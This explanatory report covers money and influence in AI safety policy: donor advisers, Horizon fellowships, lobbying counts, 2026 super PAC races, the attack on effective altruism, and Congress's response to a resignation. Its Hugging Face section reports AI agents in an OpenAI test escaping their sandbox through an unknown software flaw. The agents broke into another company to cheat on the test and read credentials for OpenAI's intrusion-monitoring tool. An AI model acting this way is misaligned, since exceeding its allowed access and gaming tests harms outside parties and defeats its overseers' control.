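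Longview's growth reflects a different way of reaching patrons. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018 to advise people who already want to give. Its staff design a strategy for each major donor, recommend grants, and run a few funds. Donors don't have to be persuaded by a stranger raising money for their own organization, or learn the field before giving. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation, though. It is double the $177 million increase in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June, as calculated in the bulletin. Coefficient Giving also began offering advice to other large donors in November 2025.

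A new patron with an adviser is less likely to start a rival AI company on impulse. But if a few advisers who know each other guide most of the money, the donors are less independent than they look, and they could all turn down a group that those advisers dislike.

Much of the new wealth belongs to people who work at AI companies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that Musk's donations helped to start, owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The foundation's AI safety figure in the table is an estimate based on that plan.

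This money is awkward for campaigns to ban superintelligence, because a ban would presumably reduce the value of the shares that the donors are giving away. Some donors might support a ban anyway, since people have given up equity in these companies before to speak freely. But they would probably be less keen on a ban than on technical research that their own employers could use. The Future of Life Institute refuses company money, but that leaves open whether to accept a gift from a company's employee.

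ControlAI has publicly appealed for a budget of $50 million a year, slightly more than the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025 and an eighth of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety. A sceptical reader asked whether the fourth or fifth person hired in Washington would be as good at getting meetings as the first. ControlAI expects them to be at least as good. It says its early staff had little or no policy experience and no political connections, so the results come from a method it can teach. New recruits start with a tested briefing, and each legislator who signs makes the next one easier to persuade, including in other countries.

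In the British campaign, people without contacts got signatures, but the pace slowed in early 2026, when each success should have been making the next easier. Other parliamentary work may explain some of the slowdown, and the United States has far more legislators left to brief. Still, a donor who pays for ten times as many briefings probably won't gain ten times as many supporters.

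## How has private money been used to influence AI policy?

Patrons and companies can spend money on AI policy in four main ways: research groups, experts who work inside government offices, lobbying, and election advertising through super PACs. Super PACs are US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. American tax law affects the choice because a charity can publish unlimited research but can lobby only within limits and can't support candidates. Donors worried about AI mostly paid for research and fellowships until late 2025, when super PACs appeared on both sides of the argument.

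### Research groups as a route into government

Research groups write for officials, but they also train people whom governments later hire. Jason Matheny, who now runs the RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation, recommended government jobs to effective altruists in a 2017 speech. He told them that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since deliberately put people who shared his fears about AI into jobs in government and at its contractors. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and that its researchers were studying AI's opportunities as well as its threats. The speech is on the record, but the claim about placements comes from one anonymous official and is weak evidence of why anyone was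 hired.

### How a Horizon fellow reaches a Senate office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks in Washington. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, then helped launch a technology think tank at Georgetown University. He found there that employers thought it risky to hire technical experts with no policy experience. He explained his solution in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

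Fellows first train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, such as a senator's office, a congressional committee or a federal department. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus money for health insurance, and recent graduates earned $70,000. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on.

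Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna relied on, incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. It also paid to launch Horizon as a separate organisation, which spent $2.66 million in its first year. Horizon had other funders by then, and Zwetsloot said it needed more. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

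Lazzaro was summarising an October 2023 Politico investigation that made the fellowships controversial. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

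The critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the source of the money. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put people in Congress who might write its rules. Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, but it had been a large donor to OpenAI.

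Zwetsloot replied that he had run the programme independently from the start. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. It says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

This is a good answer to the charge that the donor gives the fellows orders, but a weaker one to the worry about who applies. Zwetsloot went into the field because he became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society, and a fellowship on emerging technology probably attracts other people who think so. The hosts' right to choose their fellows offers some protection, though an office with a small staff has little reason to turn down a free expert.

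### What did the fellows change?

There is little published evidence that fellows changed AI policy. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he gave the example of a fellow who helped the health department run its programme of free COVID tests and masks. He expected many of the other benefits to be long-term and harder to identify, because they would come from having more people in government who could answer questions about technology.

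Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is a good result for a programme meant to start careers, but some fellows would have found such jobs anyway, and their careers in government don't show that any policy changed.

Senators' proposals offer a rough test of the fellows' influence. Heinrich, Rounds and Young wrote the May 2024 report on AI with Schumer. If their fellows had been steering them towards extinction risk, the report should have shown it, but its main recommendation was to spend more on research. Blumenthal did propose licensing advanced AI, which many people worried about extinction wanted, but Altman had already asked the Senate for regulation, so Blumenthal hardly needed a fellow to suggest it.

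Fellows may still have influenced wording, witness lists or which proposals were dropped early, but outsiders can seldom see this. In the one experiment that directly compared staffers with advocates, legislators seemed to respond slightly better to a staffer, so a fellow who becomes a trusted colleague could plausibly have influence. Zwetsloot says such programmes can't supply a fellow to every hiring manager who wants one. Researchers could therefore compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

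The programme continued after the controversy. A notice on a Rutgers University careers site advertised fellowships starting in 2027, with applications open until the end of August 2026.

### Did funders pay for too much research?

The pseudonymous writer Mass_Driver thinks funders of AI governance (work on laws and institutions to control AI) have their priorities backwards. In 2025 he estimated that the United States had about three governance researchers for every advocate, after counting roughly 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and the ten staff of his own group, the Center for AI Policy. Counting all ten as advocates would lower his ratio from 3.6 to about 3.1.

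*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in his series, argues that the main problem is incentives, which researchers already understand well enough. The head of an AI company gains a lot from releasing a product early and bears little of the harm if it goes wrong. Changing that takes a law, which somebody has to persuade legislators to pass. Researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, so the tenth researcher adds little if there are only three advocates to help. He wants fairly modest policies. Before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars, a developer should have to consult at least one other party, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator.

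Funders had reasons to hesitate. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no agreement on whether hastening AI was good or bad, and in 2023 his views on which policies would help were still tentative. Mass_Driver replies that people can know some regulation is needed without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047.

Even if some regulation is needed, a particular rule may not be workable. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and AI governance, argues that governments can't carry out current proposals properly without more technical work. The gaps it lists include how to track the changes companies make to a system after releasing it. By contrast, *Best practices already exist*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, argues that governments and companies should adopt known measures such as testing and incident reports now, because people would find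 out whether these measures are enough by using them.

Another objection is that advocacy can backfire. One commenter on Mass_Driver's post said that advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, and that Republicans, who had been neutral on the subject, turned against it because the administration adopted some of them. Mass_Driver thought the opposition was weaker than that, since the Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. But he agreed that Biden's executive order had been a mistake, and he advises advocates to insist on cosponsors from both parties. Research can also come to be seen as partisan, but more slowly.

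Mass_Driver had a direct interest in the argument. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his overview, describes the series' first post as partly a fundraiser for the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed. García Martínez, an advocate herself, agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money but gives the ratio little weight.

She is probably right about the ratio. One good paper can support hundreds of briefings, as the study of scheming models has for her, but a paper may support none if nobody turns it into a proposal. The experiments on lobbying also give little reason to expect each extra advocate to win over many legislators. The congressional staff whom Akash Wasil met wanted a bill, not a long paper. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* also argues that most governance research is several steps away from anything a policymaker could implement. People who can turn research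 into a bill may be the scarcest, and counting researchers and advocates doesn't show how many of these people there are.

### How much access does industry have?

British ministers have to publish their meetings with outside organisations. From these records, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI. Of the 530, 314 were at the technology department, or nearly five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. At least a dozen AI companies also hired outside lobbying firms.

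The two authors warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. The records therefore omit ControlAI's briefings, as well as the companies' meetings with MPs. The comparison also sets more than 50 organisations against one small campaign. Some of the 530 meetings were presumably about investment or data centres, since ministers meet companies as part of their job.

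The 530 figure is still a minimum, because ministers' advisers can meet lobbyists without recording it, and informal contact isn't recorded. The fairest comparison is probably within the technology department, whose ministers could have met more academics and campaigners but mostly met companies.

American lobbyists have to register, so it is possible to count them. García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver's figures for 2024:

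| Company | Federal lobbyists in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 126 |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | 90 |
| Meta | 65 |
| OpenAI | 18 |
| Total | 299 |

That is more than one lobbyist for every two members of Congress, not counting support staff or state lobbyists. By comparison, ControlAI's American team was equivalent to 1.2 full-time people. But Amazon also lobbies on deliveries, labour law and taxes, so only part of this effort concerned AI. OpenAI's 18 lobbyists are a closer measure of lobbying on AI alone. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, again on all subjects.

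Companies can also give directly to causes a president cares about. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen of donations by leading AI executives who met President Trump before the midterm elections. Together, the executives had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him. After the meeting, Trump said the industry should police itself. He had opposed regulation well before that, so the gifts may have rewarded his position more than they changed it.

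### The super PACs of 2026

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as the AI industry's version of Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Its largest named donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that can run advertisements without naming its donors. Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who wanted a single national framework for AI, which in practice meant light regulation that would override state laws.

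Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the rival Public First to help candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic. So AI money paid for both sides. *Position* warns that some AI rules risk keeping out smaller competitors, which would help a large company like Anthropic, though Anthropic's support may well be sincere. Neither network campaigned to ban superintelligence.

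Public First, which favoured regulation, outspent Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided. The table shows some of the most notable contests, with further details from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

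| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Public First: $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: $8 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, US Senate | Pro-industry groups: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| California, US House | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
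| Montana 1st district, US House | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district, US House | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| Florida governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds (Republican) | Donalds won |

Leading the Future made Bores its first major target because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The bill required large AI companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, and make sure their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. In its first advertisement against him, Leading the Future said he would crush innovation and that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" supported him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the second claim inaccurate.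 Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had also funded.

### Why a win doesn't show that the money worked

Super PACs often support candidates who are going to win anyway. Common Dreams cites a New York Times analysis which found that the two networks put $52.6 million into safe seats, where one party nearly always wins. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

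A group can have a high win rate even if its money has no effect. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who would each have a 97% chance of winning without its help and eight who would each have a 30% chance. It should expect about 41 winners out of 48, with 38.8 from the safe seats and 2.4 from the others, which is almost exactly Leading the Future's result. Likewise, Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it spent its money badly, because it may have chosen harder races.

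The national mood also decided many contests. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Democrats did well almost everywhere. The Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans it backed, several of whom lost. The same pattern would have appeared if its advertising had made no difference.

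Losses are no easier to interpret. The industry's help for Graham came late, and groups often send money to a candidate because she is in trouble. In the New York primary, Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much. Public First's $15 million might have narrowed his defeat, and Leading the Future's $8 million might have caused it, or voters might simply have preferred someone else. In a safe Democratic district, the primary decides who goes to Congress and fewer people vote in it, so money could matter more there than in November, but one race can't show whether it does.

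Voters may not have known that AI money was involved. Leading the Future's first advertisement for the Texas Republican Chris Gober praised him as a Trump conservative and never mentioned AI. The result of a race like his is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

Candidates who win with a group's backing may still not side with its donors. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

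Leading the Future's main purpose may have been to frighten legislators who hadn't yet taken a position. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, makes this claim in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If the threat works, a member quietly drops a bill and the super PAC spends nothing, so election records wouldn't show the effect. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will now fear the voters more than the money. But the industry has the easier task because a bill generally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future can succeed with a minority of senators on its side, while Public First needs a large majority.

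The New York race had its clearest effect on the donors. It angered people who worried about AI, including many of OpenAI's employees, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In an internal message, he called the super PAC a distraction for the company. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

### The attack on effective altruism

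In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, a movement that had helped fund AI safety work. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said organisations linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for regulation, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). A White House memo accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than families, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026).

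Three years earlier, critics quoted by Politico had feared that money from the same circle would protect technology companies from regulation. Sacks accused the circle of trying to regulate them too heavily. The two complaints conflict about the money's purpose, but both rest on the fact that a few connected people funded a lot of policy work. The connections are real. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These connections don't show that the warnings about AI are wrong, and many people outside the movement have given the same warnings.

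Effective altruism was an easy target for Republicans. In a 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists leaned left (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and he treated the attention as a chance to explain them.

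The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll, taken after the attacks began, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the attacks came during a run of alarming news about AI, so the poll doesn't show that they backfired. The attacks may have had more effect on Republican legislators and their staff, who now have a political reason to ask who is paying for a fellow or a briefing.

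## Do events, insiders and the media persuade more than outreach does?

In about nine months of work in Washington, ControlAI's small team met 18 members of Congress in person. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action on AI within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Most were Democrats. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, because a post on X commits a legislator to almost nothing and some of these members had worked on AI for years. Still, September 2026 is the best available test of whether events and insiders persuade politicians more than campaigners do.

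### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events began on July 16, when Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards and given them no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software components, and used it to get online, according to an update from OpenAI (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*.

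The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model kept for internal use. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also reached real systems from a test, according to PBS. Meta later said the same of its own models.

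House members proposed two bipartisan bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and a White House official said the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Congress then left for its summer recess.

### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He didn't reveal a secret or accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he expected the pressure to grow (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*,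 2026).

He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six, so he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise their price.

Several of his colleagues then publicly backed him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger said Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the extinction risk. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate".

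### Congress and the president respond

On 9 September, the day after the post, members of Congress did the following, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026):

- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told Sam Altman that a subcommittee he ran was investigating the Hugging Face attack.
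- Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman for information about it.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new regulator like those for nuclear power and aircraft.
- Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted urgent talks with China on safety testing.
- Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill to develop ways of tracking and controlling AI agents.

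On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on companies to slow down. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

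His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay within hours. It was less new than it seemed, because Anthropic had called in June for slowing or suspending development, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). But now the heads of three competing companies had publicly agreed on this.

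President Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. He had previously said he favoured kill switches, so the warnings may have made him less willing to support safety rules.

Two weeks later Trump invited the companies to the White House, partly to address Americans' fears about AI. On 29 September he, Amodei, Musk and the leaders of four other companies signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it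 contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). On the same day he promised never to "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The alarm led a president who called it a hoax to organise a response, but it did not persuade him to accept a rule.

### What became of the bills

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The table shows which proposals were already public when Coxon resigned.

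| Proposal | Public before 8 September? | Main effect | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Yes, introduced 23 July | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee, late November |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Yes, draft in June, introduced 23 July | Outside audits, incident reports, and a power to suspend dangerous development | Trahan was rewriting it, late November |
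| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Yes, plan announced 3 September | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Still a proposal, early December |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Unclear, but WLRN calls it "revived" | Testing with government experts and a duty to take reasonable care | Under negotiation, mid-September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | No, announced 9 September | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Not yet introduced, mid-September |

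The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors. John Thune was the majority leader, Ted Cruz chaired the committee responsible, and Amy Klobuchar led for the Democrats. The draft mainly targeted catastrophes such as AI helping someone build nuclear or biological weapons. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a version on 15 September that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The senators were also discussing whether to block some state laws.

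Gold and Wu report that OpenAI supported these talks most, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The groups that most wanted Congress to act were therefore sceptical of the bill with the best chance of passing a Republican Senate. No later report shows that the three senators agreed, and Thune and Cruz will lose their positions when Democrats take over in January.

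Ted Lieu hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cited when they introduced it. The attack began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. ControlAI's shutdown amendment in Britain had a similar gap.

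Jay Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Instead his co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would let states keep stricter laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. This requirement is one of the few changes that the September warnings could have inspired, since both Coxon and Amodei were worried about self-improving AI.

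The interest had at least lasted into December. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus, and House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post. The Democrats were still arguing about a select committee on AI, which some incoming committee chairs opposed because it would take over part of their work.

At the start of December, the AI measure with the most momentum in Congress was a proposal to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Leaders of both parties in the House supported it, though it did not address loss of control. Legislators may act on a different AI issue from the one campaigners have spent years explaining.

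### Did the incident do it?

The Hugging Face attack comes up throughout the legislative response. Hawley's inquiry and Blumenthal's letter were about the attack, not Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone. Gottheimer and Lawler cited it to justify their bill, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. A sceptical legislator could also check it, because OpenAI had admitted it and Hugging Face had noticed it independently. Nobody had to accept a theory about superintelligence to see that AI agents had broken into another company.

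But the two senators wrote to Altman seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and one day after Coxon's post. The recess explains part of the delay, though senators can send letters during a recess. OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August may also have contributed. It seems likely that the incident gave them something to investigate and Coxon's post prompted them to write that week.

Coincidence can easily be mistaken for influence in such a busy period. On 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, the House passed a defence bill that included a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Members would have had to write that provision before they knew about the attack. Senator Mark Warner proposed security testing by the National Security Agency shortly before the disclosure, then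 cited the incident as proof that the testing was needed.

American local officials' support for regulating AI rose after ChatGPT's release, which is another case of opinion changing with events. Although campaigns can't arrange such events, they can prepare for them.

### Why this insider and not the others?

People with better credentials had given the same warning before Coxon did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of three resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Unlike Leike, Coxon was not well known in the field, so seniority can't explain the difference.

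Coxon's financial sacrifice doesn't explain the post's early spread either, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the story about his equity on 9 September. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Congress didn't react the same way. Coxon's sacrifice probably helped later by countering the suspicion that he was advertising his employer's product.

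His colleagues' support may have mattered more. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made alarming claims before. The person who leads alignment research at the same company and still works there is harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who has quit.

Sharma's resignation is the closest comparison. He left the same company over similar fears seven months earlier and had little effect on Congress. The Hugging Face attack happened between the two departures, and public opinion on data centres shifted from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. But Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was also vaguer, and senior colleagues didn't support him on the same scale. One comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.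 In July, after the attack, more than 1,100 AI company employees, including founders of Anthropic, also signed a warning, but it caused much less stir than one man's post.

Some of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which people repeat a claim they find plausible, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible to others. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, and may start from something as trivial as which accounts share a post first. A campaigner who copied everything Coxon did might therefore get a million views, as Sharma did.

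### How much was groundwork?

At least three of the five proposals in the table existed before Coxon resigned. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban five days earlier. On 8 September, the day of the resignation, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a superintelligence bill written by ControlAI, but MPs have to reserve a slot for such a bill in advance. The resignation therefore brought attention to these proposals but did not create them. The 70 or more British parliamentarians who wrote to the prime minister three days later presumably had both the bill and the resignation in mind, and nobody can say how many would have signed without either.

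The Kill Switch Act was probably also partly written before OpenAI's disclosure, since Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill with revenue thresholds, deadlines and a scale of fines two days later. ControlAI and three other advocacy groups supported it when it came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The groups must have seen it or heard about it beforehand, though this doesn't show that they suggested it. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk long before ControlAI opened its American campaign.

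Earlier outreach also seems to have reached few people. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Researchers had been speaking at hearings, forums and private meetings in Congress since 2023, so either most members didn't attend or they forgot. Even Miotti, who had good reason to credit ControlAI's own briefings, credited Coxon with getting lawmakers' attention.

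Some outreach may have made members less receptive. An unnamed senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions to the office usually damage their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee on AI because it would save staff from having to learn the subject.

Nobody appears to have measured whether legislators who had been briefed reacted differently in September from those who hadn't. Solender's count of dozens doesn't settle the question. Some members who spoke out without meeting ControlAI may have heard its message from an aide. The members who responded first were often already interested in AI, which would also have made them more likely to accept a briefing.

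A rough study would still be possible. ControlAI knows which offices it met before 8 September, and the members' posts, letters and bills are public. Researchers could compare those offices with offices that had agreed to a meeting but hadn't yet had it when Coxon resigned. Both groups had agreed to meet, so the comparison would remove much of the selection effect. However, the second group may be so small that only a large difference would be detectable.

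Events also make outreach easier, so it is misleading to treat the two as rivals. Outreach that failed in June might have worked in September with the same wording. Sanders used Coxon's post to invite senators to his private briefing. In early December, the advocacy group Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt the most advanced AI development, with a budget of at least a million dollars.

### The case for not reacting

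Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said an emergency session to regulate AI would be a mistake. He told CNN that if Congress rushed in, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted Congress to talk to AI executives first and to treat AI as it had treated earlier technologies. Trump said existing criminal and regulatory powers were enough, and that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres.

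The Kill Switch Act is some evidence for Johnson's point about haste. Its sponsors introduced it in two days, and it may not cover the incident they were responding to. A committee would have had time to notice that. But haste was not the main problem in Congress in 2026. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft from June, and the House had not voted on it six months later.

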